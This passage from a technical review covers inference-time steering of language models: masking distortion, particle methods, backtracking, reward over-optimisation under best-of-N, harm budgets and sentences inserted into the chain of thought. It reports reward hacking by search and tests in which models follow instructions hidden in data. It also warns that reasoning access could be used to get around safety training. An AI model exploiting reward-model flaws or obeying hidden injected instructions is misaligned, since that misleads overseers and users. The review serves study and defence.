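Here $m$ is 1 if at least one continuation of the prefix would satisfy the rule and 0 otherwise, and $Z_t$ is the share of the model's probability that remains after masking.

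A model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and one token can cover several symbols of the grammar, so systems compute much of the mask of allowed tokens in advance. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, made this step about 18 times faster without slowing generation.

Masking works less well for requiring that a text include a particular word. Almost any partial text can still be continued to include the word, so the mask does nothing until the model is about to stop. The mask then prevents it from stopping, and the model has to fit the word into an answer that was otherwise complete.

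### Why validity is not enough

Masking accounts for whether a good ending is possible, but not how likely it is. In the earlier A/B example, a good ending follows A only 10% of the time and B 90% of the time. Because both can end well, masking keeps the model's original probability of 0.8 for A and then forces a good ending. The correct probability of A among good endings is about 0.31.

The distortion is easiest to see in the probability of a whole valid text:

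$$q_{\text{mask}}(y) = \frac{p(y)}{\prod_t Z_t}, \qquad p^*(y) = \frac{p(y)}{Z}$$

True conditioning divides the probability of every valid text by the same constant, whereas masking divides it by the product of the shares of probability that the mask keeps at each step of that text. After A, the mask removes 90% of the probability, so the good text that begins with A becomes ten times as likely. After B, it removes 10%, so the good text that begins with B becomes about 1.1 times as likely. Masking therefore favours the texts along which it removes the most probability.

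*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a starker case in a real model, Mixtral-8x7B. When asked for a string of 0s and 1s ending in 1, the model complied about 90% of the time. When masking enforced a grammar that allowed only 00000 and the five-digit strings beginning with 1, the output ended in 1 only 30% of the time. The model started with 0 about half the time, and the mask then forced it to complete 00000.

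The same thing happens in ordinary prose. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which a model had to continue "The Fed says" using only words of five letters or fewer. Masking produced fragments such as "mortg" and "infl", which obey the rule as they stand but would break it if completed as the obvious words, "mortgage" and "inflation".

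### Restoring the right proportions

Park and colleagues call sampling from the correctly conditioned distribution grammar-aligned decoding. Their algorithm, ASAp, starts as ordinary masking, which amounts to assuming that every permitted prefix has a value of 1. After each sample, it works backwards from the end of the text, adds up the probability that the mask removed at each point, and lowers its estimates of these values to match. A single sample of 00000 shows that an opening 0 almost never leads to a valid string. The estimates never fall below the true values and converge on them with enough samples.

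ASAp can need a great many samples to converge. The researchers drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 problems with Mistral-7B. On one program-writing problem, ASAp produced a correct program 1,588 times and masking 12 times. On another, which turned full names into initials, masking was correct 363 times and ASAp 69. ASAp converged slowly on that second problem, and masking happened to be biased towards the model's most likely answer. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp is slow because it has to encounter each error before it can rule it out, and the number of possible errors can grow exponentially with length. The paper does not dispute that the method works well when a few errors account for most of the invalid probability. *AdapTrack* (2025), which also backtracks to revise tokens within a draft, came closer to the correct distribution than ASAp on all four datasets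 tested.

Lew and colleagues instead correct the distortion with a particle method. The system extends each draft under the mask and, at every step, multiplies the draft's weight by $Z_t$, the share of probability that the mask allowed. Of ten drafts in the A/B example, about eight would start with A and two with B. The A drafts would each have a weight of 0.1 and the B drafts 0.9, for totals of 0.8 and 1.8. A's share of the total weight is then 0.8/2.6, or 31%, as it should be. With this method, the Fed sentence continued "it will buy $100B in debt per month."

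Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, extended the approach to rules about meaning. In their database task, the model turns a question into an SQL query. The grammar ensures that each column name exists somewhere in the database, but not that it belongs to a table in the query. Checking table membership for every candidate token would be too slow, so a second program checks the drafts, and the results change the drafts' weights. For Python, the second program runs the unfinished code on a test case and looks for errors.

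The table gives scores with ten drafts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The molecule score measures how drug-like the result is, and the others measure accuracy. The Python task had no grammar because the model already wrote valid Python reliably.

| Method | Planning goals | Molecules | Python | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Masking | 0.09 | 0.19 | – | 0.56 |
| Masking, distortion corrected | 0.08 | 0.23 | – | 0.60 |
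| The same, with slow checks | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| The same, copying promising drafts along the way | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.62 |

Correcting the distortion added about 0.04 on two tasks and nothing on the third, so the bias was mild on these tasks. Loula and colleagues suspect it is worse in ordinary prose. The larger gains came from the slow checks and from copying drafts, although some of these checks used information unavailable to the unguided model. For example, the check for planning goals simulated a correct plan.

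### Grammar practice for language learners

A rule can also concern grammar of the kind taught in school. In *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*, McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues (2026) steered small chatbots to use constructions that a learner is practising, such as "enjoy" followed by an -ing verb. While the model writes, a quick check for the word "enjoy" favours drafts that are heading towards the construction. A stricter check parses the finished reply and rejects "I enjoy something", because "something" is not a verb.

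With eight drafts, a model with half a billion parameters used the target construction in 98% of replies, up from 58% with one draft. The best earlier result was 96%, from a 70-billion-parameter model with detailed prompts and an extra validation step. With four drafts, restricting the small model to about 3,400 beginner-level word forms lowered its success rate from 95% to 85%. With eight drafts, the restricted model reached 94%.

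In a harder test with up to six constructions in one reply, an 8-billion-parameter Llama averaged 78% with 32 drafts and 69% when guided by FUDGE's trained classifiers. But in the first experiment, using 32 drafts slowed this model to 60 words per minute, below the 70 to 90 that learners typically read.

Writing a check for every construction by hand would take a long time, so McCurdy and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write them. It produced usable checks for all but four of the 1,222 skills in the English Grammar Profile, a reference list for teachers. But some skills are hard to define exactly. One is using "but" to add an unexpected contrast, and even human judges can disagree about what is unexpected. A program can therefore enforce its own definition perfectly and still miss what the teacher meant.

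### Does a required format make reasoning worse?

In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that models reasoned less accurately when they had to answer in formats such as JSON, and that stricter requirements reduced accuracy more. Systems that return JSON usually ask for the format in the prompt and also enforce it during generation, so either could have caused the drop, though many researchers blamed masking.

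*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it with a mask. Across six open-weight models, accuracy was 61.5% with free-form answers, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when a mask also enforced it. Most of the loss therefore came from asking for the format. Structured answers tended to be shorter, and correct answers most often became wrong where the format had changed the length most.

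Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that masking can't lower accuracy if the prompt, the reasoning and the expected format stay the same and the rule permits the correct answer. In the formula above, masking divides the correct answer's probability by a product that is never greater than 1, so that probability can't fall. On a task that involves joining the last letters of names, masking the final answer improved the accuracy of all six models tested by about 3 to 6 percentage points. Besides fixing the format, those masks helped by excluding some answers that could not be right.

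This is consistent with the finding that masking distorts the output, because one result compares masking with the unguided model and the other compares it with true conditioning. Suppose the only correct answer in the A/B example is B with its good ending. The unguided model writes it 18% of the time, masking raises that to 20%, and true conditioning raises it to 69%. If the correct answer were A with its good ending, masking would do better than conditioning, at 80% against 31%.

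The proof also assumes that the reasoning stays fixed, but a mask that covers the reasoning can change it, and the evidence on such masks is less reassuring. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that enforcing JSON lowered scores by 1.2 percentage points on Qwen3-8B, a noisy 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B, while asking for JSON without enforcing it made much less difference. Lee and colleagues found an even larger drop when they enforced XML on a commercial model, GPT-5.4-nano. Its mathematics accuracy fell by 59 points, and it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Enforcing JSON did no such harm, so the model's training may not have covered other formats. Masking is probably harmless for most models most of the time, but not reliably so.

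### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

A format does the clearest damage when it leaves no room for reasoning. If a grammar permits only "yes" or "no", the model has to answer after a single pass through its layers. In *CRANE*, Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a model restricted this way cannot solve some problems, such as deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network. The limit disappears if the grammar allows free reasoning before the answer. Their system, which alternates between free and constrained text, gained up to 10 percentage points on symbolic reasoning tests.

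Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, shows how much one extra field can matter. On hard mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 56% in free text and 17% when it had to return only an answer in JSON. Adding a field for reasoning brought it back to 59%. A long, elaborate template caused trouble even though it included reasoning fields, but most of the loss disappeared when the model reasoned freely before filling it in:

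| Model | Free text | Elaborate JSON throughout | Free reasoning, then JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.0% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 54.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 42.0% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.6% | 37.4% | 56.7% |

These experiments used prompts to get JSON, without masking. Fan argues that formatting competes with reasoning for a model's limited capacity, but Haiku struggled largely because it ran out of tokens. With four times the token limit, it scored 84% in JSON. GPT-4o-mini had not run out, and a higher limit barely helped it, so the capacity explanation fits that model better.

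Lee and colleagues got similar results from open-weight models. Answering freely and reformatting in a second call significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. Letting the model think privately before a formatted answer helped in 43 but hurt in 11, and it did not restore the quality of creative and other open-ended writing. The second call is safer but uses roughly twice as many tokens.

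### What structured-output features promise

Commercial providers sell several versions of this control, with different guarantees. A basic JSON mode ensures that the output parses, but not that it has particular fields. Schema enforcement also guarantees the required fields and types. Forced function calling makes the model return arguments for a named piece of software, and in practice it may leave the model no room to reason first. On the hard mathematics problems, Fan found that GPT-4o-mini scored 60% in free text, 51% in JSON mode and 10% with forced function calling.

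None of these features guarantees that the contents are right. A schema that requires a birth year to be a whole number will accept both 1815 and 1915. It also doesn't check whether the model chose the right function to call. Even the format can fail if the answer reaches its token limit before the last bracket. In Lee and colleagues' tests of open-weight models, masking raised the share of valid outputs from 56% to 92%, leaving 8% invalid. *Inference for Reasoning Models* recommends measuring the intended model's accuracy with and without enforcement before using it, and asking for the format in the prompt instead if enforcement lowers accuracy too much.

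## What happens when the guide is wrong

A guide can be slightly off at every step, and over a long text the small errors add up until the output no longer follows the intended distribution. Correcting this requires a better way of using the guide's scores. The scores can also have a flaw that matters only among the highest-scoring texts, so that these are not the best ones and a wider search finds more bad texts with high scores. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking, and the remedy is to trust the scores less.

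### Small errors over many steps

Rohatgi and colleagues show how errors compound with their three-letter example, in which the model writes a, b and c with equal probability and the rule forbids c. Suppose a learned guide scores every prefix correctly, except that it scores prefixes ending in a 10% too high. At each step the system weights a at 1.1 and b at 1, so it writes a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 0.524, instead of 0.5.

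Over 100 letters, that means about 52 a's instead of 50. The standard deviation of the count is about 5, so nobody would notice the difference. Over 10,000 letters there are about 238 extra a's, and the standard deviation is only 50. The output is nearly five standard deviations from what the target distribution would produce, even though no score was more than 10% wrong. The excess grows in proportion to the length, while the standard deviation grows with its square root, so keeping the excess to the same number of standard deviations in a text four times as long requires halving the guide's error.

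This happens because the values in the exact next-token rule no longer cancel from one step to the next. The system divides by the average of the guide's scores one step ahead. With true values, that average would equal the score of the current prefix. With this guide, the average is 1.05 times the true value, while the score is 1.1 times the true value after an a and exactly right after a b. Each a therefore introduces a factor of 1.1/1.05, each b introduces a factor of 1/1.05, and these factors multiply across steps.

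If each score equals the average of the scores one step ahead, the errors do not build up, even when the scores are for a slightly different goal. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that scores implied by a language model's own probabilities have this property automatically. They think this explains why such scores have seemed to work better for step-by-step guidance than scores fitted by regression, although the implied scores may be harder to learn.

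Their other example is a guide that is one step late. The model writes random 0s and 1s, and the reward favours 1s enough that they make up about 73% of the digits in the target distribution. The guide gives each prefix the value that was correct one digit earlier. Its values are never off by more than a factor of about 1.9, but it scores both candidates for the next digit the same, so the system still writes 1s only half the time. Real verifiers may well behave like this when an error in a proof becomes visible only once a later line relies on it.

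### Letting the system erase

The remedy that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), can delete what it has just written. It treats all possible prefixes as a tree, with the empty text at the root and the finished texts at the leaves. Ordinary guidance only ever moves towards the leaves. VGB takes a random walk, choosing each move with a probability proportional to these weights, where $\hat V$ is the guide's score:

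$$\text{erase the last step: } \hat V(y_{\le t}) \qquad\quad \text{add the step } y_{t+1}\text{: } p(y_{t+1} \mid y_{\le t})\, \hat V(y_{\le t+1})$$

(The version in the proofs also stays where it is half the time, for technical reasons.)

Late information is now useful. In the example with 0s and 1s, the late guide still can't help choose the next digit, but the scores of the prefixes one step ahead indicate whether the *last* digit was a good one. When VGB moves from a prefix in the middle of the text, it erases a final 0 about 65% of the time and a final 1 about 41% of the time, so the 1s tend to remain.

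The method also corrects errors the guide makes in the middle of a text. In the long run, the walk crosses each branch of the tree equally often in both directions, at a rate proportional to $p(y_{\le t})\,\hat V(y_{\le t})$ for the longer of the two prefixes that the branch connects. A finished text has only one branch, so the walk visits each finished text $y$ at a rate proportional to $p(y)\,\hat V(y)$. If the system uses the exact weight for finished texts, for instance by running a proof checker, these rates give the tilted distribution. Wrong scores for unfinished texts then change only how long the walk takes to reach that distribution.

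### What the guarantees assume

The strongest theorem about VGB requires exact weights for finished texts and a guide that is within a fixed factor of the true value for *every* prefix. The number of moves then grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, $H$. The walk is at a finished text only about $1/H$ of the time, so the system may have to run it about $H$ times, for a total of roughly $H^3$ moves. Making the walk stay longer at finished texts brings the total back to roughly $H^2$. A text of 100 steps could still take on the order of 10,000 moves, compared with 100 for ordinary guidance. The extra moves are easier to accept when a step is a paragraph than when it is a token.

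Learned guides rarely come with an error guarantee for every prefix. A second theorem requires only that the errors be moderate on average over prefixes from the target distribution, and it does not need exact final weights. Its guarantee is much weaker, namely that most texts typical of the target keep at least some minimum fraction of the probability they should have. For 100 steps, an average error of 10% and a failure rate of 10%, that minimum is about 1/58,000. The result is mainly useful for systems that draw many texts and select among them.

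The usual squared-error training also does not guarantee these assumptions, since at best it keeps the errors small on average over the training texts. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that under several conditions of this kind, including a small average error on the model's own texts, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to sample well. The target may concentrate on prefixes that the unguided model seldom writes, and the guide has had the least training on those. They leave open when standard training produces a good enough guide.

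### Backtracking in experiments

The experiments used a simplified VGB that stops as soon as it reaches a finished text, which can bias the output. It still did better than ordinary stepwise sampling on most measures. With guides trained on the three-letter task, its output was closer to the target, and its advantage grew with length. In a task where the value is very hard to learn at some positions, it found valid texts in less time.

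The next test used balanced brackets, known as the Dyck grammar. A small model had been trained on sequences in which 80% of the brackets were square, and it then had to complete a sequence that began with 16 round ones. It handled this unfamiliar opening poorly. The researchers compared VGB with blockwise versions of best-of-N and rejection sampling under many settings, with a similar number of model calls. No setting of the other methods clearly beat VGB on both accuracy and variety.

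On a more realistic task, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function that appends an item to a list. The researchers compared only valid outputs to measure how well each method preserved the natural mix of test cases. VGB's error in the distribution of lengths was 69.8, against 92.2 for stepwise sampling. The two methods were about equal on the types of object in the tests and the share of distinct tests (37.4% against 37.0%).

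Backtracking can also help with hard rules when there is no trained guide. The same small model had to write 32 tokens of English without the letter "e". Masking has to continue from the text already written, however awkward, but VGB can go back and rephrase. VGB's score for a permitted prefix was a constant raised to the number of tokens still to be written, and the constant controlled how readily it erased text. Over a broad range of constants, GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences as more coherent than those from masking, and a larger Qwen model assigned them higher probability. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that these benefits mostly require extra computation.

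### How accurate does a guide have to be?

Zhu and Lu measure a guide's accuracy by its Bellman error, the largest proportional gap between a prefix's score and the average score one step ahead. In the three-letter example this is 5%. For a Bellman error of $\varepsilon$ and $T$ steps, they prove that in the worst case the work must grow at least in proportion to

$$(1+\varepsilon)^{2T/3}$$

With 100 steps, this factor is about 2 for an error of 1%, 26 for 5% and 190,000 for 20%. With 1,000 steps, even a 1% error gives about 760. The work therefore grows exponentially with the number of steps $T$ unless the error is roughly $1/T$ or smaller.

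A system that follows one guided draft without correction needs a more accurate guide. Zhu and Lu show that the probability it gives any set of texts differs from the target probability by at most $2T\varepsilon$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $\varepsilon$ is the Bellman error. For 100 steps, this bound is below 1, the largest possible difference, only if the Bellman error is below 0.5%.

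This is compatible with the result for VGB, which works despite a 5% Bellman error over 10,000 letters, because the two cases differ in whether errors accumulate in the scores. The lower bound covers guides whose errors all point the same way, which makes early scores wrong by an enormous factor. In the three-letter example, the scores fluctuate from step to step but stay within 10% of the true values. Limiting the error at each step to $1/T$ is enough to prevent large accumulated errors, since 1% over 100 steps compounds to a factor of at most 2.7. A less consistent guide can still be useful if its scores stay close to the true values and the system can backtrack.

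Zhu and Lu also analyse a remedy that replaces whole drafts instead of erasing single steps. The system writes a complete guided draft, records how far the guided choices departed from the target, and uses that record to decide whether the new draft should replace the current one. If the Bellman error is small enough, the work grows roughly with $T^3$, as for VGB, and the number of drafts grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required. In their bound for the basic particle method, by contrast, halving the permitted error doubles the number of drafts.

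### When more search makes answers worse

These corrections all depend on the score of a finished text being right. If the score is wrong, sampling more faithfully from the tilted distribution only reproduces the mistake. Suppose a reward model ranks answers sensibly except at the very top. In this example, with invented numbers, answers in the bottom 90% by score are correct half the time, those in the next 9% are correct 90% of the time, and those in the top 1% are polished but never correct. Best-of-N then behaves as follows.

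| Answers drawn (N) | Chance of choosing from the top 1% | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 53% |
| 10 | 10% | 67% |
| 100 | 63% | 33% |
| 500 | 99% | 1% |

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare over-optimisation to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's value. Most experiments on over-optimisation use best-of-N because N is a convenient way to control how hard the system searches.

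The pattern also appears with real reward models. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) had several language models answer the GSM8K mathematics problems and chose among the answers with a reward model called OASST. As N grew, the reward of the chosen answers kept rising, but their accuracy rose and then fell. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used the same reward model with Llama-3.2-3B and up to 512 answers. The table gives accuracy in percent at the best value of N and at N = 512. BigBench-Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and the penalty is a defence described below.

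| Answer chosen by | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, best N | MATH-500, N = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best N | BigBench-Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On one problem, the reward model ranked a long, neatly numbered solution first out of 1,000, although it halved the wrong person's amount of laundry and reached the wrong answer. On another, the reward model ranked a short, correct solution 976th.

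Searching over steps carries the same risk. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, ran beam search over reasoning steps on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, with up to four drafts and four candidate continuations of each. When the search scored candidates by the model's own confidence in the text, the widest search left Qwen's accuracy unchanged and lowered Llama's by 5.4 percentage points and Mistral's by 3.9. When a trained process verifier supplied the scores, the same search raised accuracy by 3.4 points for Qwen, 6.2 for Llama and 8.9 for Mistral. Llama's drop is uncertain because its results became much more variable as the search widened, but the contrast between the two scoring methods is clear.

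Dalal and colleagues attribute the losses to random noise in the scores. If a correct step is better than a wrong one by $\Delta$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, they put the largest useful number of candidates at

$$\hat n = 1 + e^{\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}$$

which is about 3 when the gap equals the noise and 8 when it is twice as large. The formula does identify roughly when the best-scoring wrong candidate should overtake a single correct one. But it does not follow that search then becomes harmful. With equal noise on every candidate, the correct one is still more likely to score highest than any particular wrong one, so choosing by score still beats choosing at random. For more search to make things worse, the score has to *favour* certain wrong answers, as the polished nonsense does in the example above. Fluent but mistaken reasoning steps are a likely culprit when the score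 measures confidence.

### Limiting how far the output can move

The KL penalty in the standard objective is the oldest defence, but it is weaker than it looks. Suppose one text in a million exploits a flaw in the reward model. A distribution with a KL divergence of only 2 from the original model can still put about 18% of its probability on such texts. If the reward model overrates them by enough, the objective will favour that distribution. Khalaf and colleagues cite work by Kwa and colleagues showing that a KL penalty can fail in this way during fine-tuning when the reward model occasionally makes extreme errors.

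Best-of-N with 19 answers also has a KL divergence of about 2, but it would include one of those texts only about 0.002% of the time. It never makes a text more than N times as likely as before. This cap provides its protection, which disappears as N grows.

Huang and colleagues therefore replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the square of how much more likely each text becomes. Raising the probability of a text from one in a million to 18% produces a chi-squared divergence of more than 30,000, so the penalty rules it out. Their algorithm draws N answers and accepts one at random. An answer's chance of being accepted rises with its reward, up to a limit. They prove that drawing more answers beyond a certain point does no harm, and in their GSM8K experiments accuracy levelled off where best-of-N declined.

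They also prove that no selection method can fully compensate for a bad reward model. If the desired answers make up a fraction $1/C$ of what the model writes and the reward model's mean squared error is $\varepsilon^2$, then in the worst case any method loses at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ of true reward. With a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the worst-case loss is at least 0.1 if one answer in 16 is good and 0.25 if one in 100 is. Guidance is therefore least dependable on tasks that the model rarely gets right by itself, which are the tasks where people need it most.

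### Distrusting unfamiliar answers

A general limit on movement also holds back answers that are unusual because they are good. Yu and colleagues object that this makes the chi-squared method too conservative, and that it often struggles to beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N. (Block is an author of both papers.) Yu and colleagues instead lower the scores of individual answers that are unlike the ordinary answers used to train a small network. The network learns to predict the reward model's internal activations on those ordinary answers. It predicts poorly on strange answers, and the system subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the reward.

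On GSM8K this removed most of the decline and also improved the best result. The other two benchmarks are a harder test because the small network was trained only on GSM8K answers. On those, the penalty alone did better than the penalty combined with the reward model. Some of the gain may come from formatting. The problems required the final answer in a set form, which the overrated laundry solution did not use, and the penalty tends to favour answers that do. The penalty might also lower the score of a correct answer that uses an original method, because it differs from the network's training examples.

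Another option is the softer form of best-of-N, which usually but not always picks the top scorer. Khalaf and colleagues call this hedging. In a simulation where the reward model misranked only the top 5% of answers, well-tuned hedging earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-N with about 50 or more answers. The benefit can be smaller in practice. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested hedging on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions. In one setting, hedging raised the share of tasks completed safely from 48.7% to 53.0% and cut violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. No single level of randomness was best for every kind of error.

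The right amount of randomness, or the right N, depends on how true reward changes as selection gets stronger. HedgeTune, the tuning method of Khalaf and colleagues, estimates this from a sample of answers with both the guide's score and a trusted score, and looks for the point where true reward stops rising. They state that any bounded true reward has at most one such turning point, which seems too strong. If the only good answers are those between the 50th and 70th percentiles by score and those in the top 1%, best-of-N picks a good answer 21% of the time with one answer, 26% with two, 13% with eight and 63% with a hundred. Checking a range of settings is therefore safer than stopping at the first peak. The trusted scores are harder to obtain, though people need to collect them only once for a given model and guide.

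### Giving safety its own budget

A single score can hide a trade between helpfulness and harm. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, keep the two apart until the last moment. One model scores helpfulness, $r$, another scores harm, $c$, and the system selects answers by

$$r_\lambda = r - \lambda c$$

The method calculates $\lambda$ from a small set of prompts with several sampled answers each, rather than guessing it. Raising $\lambda$ can only lower the average harm of the tilted distribution, so a simple search finds the smallest value that brings that harm within a chosen limit. In best-of-N tests, smaller values left harm above the limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness for little extra safety.

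The calculation is exact for the tilted distribution over complete answers, but only a rule of thumb for token-level guidance. On the main evaluation, every token-level method was less helpful than the unguided model. The budget also limits only the average harm. An average of 10 may come from answers that all score 10, or from a set where half score 0 and half score 20.

In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) instead give each answer a budget for harm. Their system, InferenceGuard, starts the budget at 10 and subtracts the harm of each token as the model writes. Once a draft has used up its budget, InferenceGuard gives it a very bad score however helpful it is, and a beam search moves to other drafts. Unlike a fixed $\lambda$, which penalises safe and unsafe drafts alike, this method doesn't penalise a draft that is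 within its budget.

An ideal version of the system provably stays within the budget with probability one, if that is possible at all. The working system did so for 91% of answers with Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and for all answers with Beaver-7B-v3, which did. Versions of best-of-N, beam search and ARGS with a fixed $\lambda$ did not reliably stay within the budget, and ARGS kept its answers safe largely by making them very short. But both the theorem and these percentages define safety by the harm model that guides the search. If that model fails to recognise a kind of harm, the system can produce that harm and still score 100%.

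### Checking with a different judge

The obvious way to detect such blind spots is to use an evaluator that played no part in the guidance. An answer key revealed the decline on GSM8K, and a second classifier showed that part of the nested particle method's apparent success at steering towards toxic text wasn't real. People can use such an evaluator to decide when to stop searching, although it doesn't prevent over-optimisation. Once they use it to choose among many settings, they begin to favour settings that score well because of its flaws.

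Whether a defence appears to work can also depend on the evaluator. Chittepu and colleagues scored the same answers with a reward model and a harm model, and again with GPT-4o-mini. By the first two models' scores, best-of-N without a harm penalty gave very harmful answers and the calculated $\lambda$ gave the best balance. GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly changed with $\lambda$.

They argue that GPT-4o-mini treated helpfulness and harmlessness as one overall impression of quality. Its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the pair of specialised models. That is a plausible reason to prefer the specialised models for measuring the trade-off. But those models appear to come from the same project as the preference data behind the guide, so they may share some of its errors. Human ratings of a sample of the answers would better settle the disagreement.

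## Writing guidance into the model's reasoning

A guide can also supply text, which the system inserts partway through the chain of thought. This method needs no scores, logits or hidden states, and anyone can read afterwards exactly what the guide added. But it requires write access to the reasoning, which most providers of closed models don't offer. It also assumes that a model's written reasoning determines its answer, which is only partly true.

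### Making the model stop or continue

Models trained to reason at length often write far more than a problem needs. Zhu and Li (2025), in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, call this overthinking. They cite evidence that the first solution in a chain of thought is usually correct and that later ones add little.

Budget forcing, which Muennighoff and colleagues introduced in *s1* (2025), directly controls the length of the reasoning. When the reasoning reaches a set number of tokens, the system inserts the marker that closes it, and the model has to answer from the reasoning so far. To get more reasoning, the system replaces that marker with "Wait" when the model produces it, which tends to make the model re-examine its work. The system does little more than count tokens, so it can't detect whether the model is close to an answer or repeating itself. When Zhang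 and colleagues used "Wait" to prolong an ordinary model's answers, they found that the extra length wasn't always worthwhile.

A method called NoThink sets the reasoning budget to zero by giving the model an empty reasoning section that is already closed. When Xia and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 97.2% to 86.0% on MATH-500 and from 76.0% to 30.0% on AIME 2024. The model still wrote about 6,500 tokens for each AIME problem, presumably because it did much of its working in the answer.

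DEER uses somewhat more information to decide when to stop. It asks the model for a trial answer at natural breaks in the reasoning and stops if the model's confidence in that answer is high. With a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, this halved the number of tokens used on MATH-500 but lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 77.8%. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell by only 1.6 points, but token use fell by only 10%. Confidence seems to be a better stopping signal for some models than for others.

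### One sentence at the start

An inserted sentence can also focus the reasoning on a particular point. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes a monitor that appends a prepared sentence when the latest tokens match one of a list of trigger strings. The trigger can be the marker that opens the reasoning, the marker that closes it, or a word such as "wait" or "Hmm" in between. For example, if a user wants an itinerary without commas, the monitor starts the reasoning with "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas."

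The first test used IFEval, a set of 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check. The inserted sentence raised the share of responses that followed every instruction by 3.0 to 6.7 percentage points across four models. The gain was largest for the 32-billion-parameter R1-Qwen model, but the method beat a prompt that repeated the instructions by only 1.9 points. Most of the benefit for that model seems to come from repeating the instructions, rather than from doing so inside the reasoning.

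Placement mattered more in the second test. The SEP dataset hides an unrelated instruction in the data the model is supposed to process, and the model should ignore that instruction. The inserted sentence told the model to follow instructions in the task block but not those in the data block. The table gives the percentage of hidden instructions each model ignored.

| Model | Original prompt | Sentence in the reasoning | Reminder in the prompt | Both |
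|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 57.6 | 60.8 | 57.6 | 62.6 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 34.0 | 38.4 | 38.4 | 41.8 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 34.8 | 50.2 | 46.2 | 66.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 22.2 | 31.4 | 36.2 | 43.4 |

Putting the reminder in both the prompt and the reasoning worked best for every model, and performance on the main task changed by less than a percentage point. Neither placement alone was better for every model, since QwQ-32B did better with the reminder in its prompt. The smallest model's high starting score probably doesn't show better resistance to hidden instructions, because the model may have been less able to carry them out. In the best result for a 32-billion-parameter model, the model still followed a third of the hidden instructions.

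The third test measured safety on XSTest, which mixes 200 harmful requests with 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous. The R1-Qwen models answered nearly all the harmless requests but refused fewer than 20% of the harmful ones. Opening the reasoning with "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant" raised refusals of harmful requests by more than 40 percentage points. The share of harmless requests answered fell by less than 2 points for the two larger models and by more for the smallest. With a prompt that also put safety first, R1-Qwen-32B refused about 75% of harmful requests and answered about 95% of harmless ones, close to GPT-4o's results.

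The same paper reports several variations on the safety test:

- Inserting the sentence in the middle or near the end of the reasoning worked less well than inserting it at the start.
- A longer, more detailed safety text produced more refusals of harmful requests, but also of harmless ones.
- Writing "you" in place of "I" made almost no difference.
- Having a second model monitor and rewrite the reasoning sometimes did better than a fixed sentence, at the price of more computation.

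The researchers suggest that the early advantage arises because a line of reasoning becomes harder to redirect the longer it runs. They also measured attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. While reasoning, the model attended mostly to what it had already reasoned and little to the prompt, so a sentence placed in the reasoning received more attention than the same advice in the prompt. This fits the SEP results for most of the models, though an attention map shows only which tokens the model drew on, not how much they changed the answer.

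They also caution providers to weigh the risk before giving the public this kind of access, since malicious users could insert their own text to get around safety training.

### A controller that chooses each move

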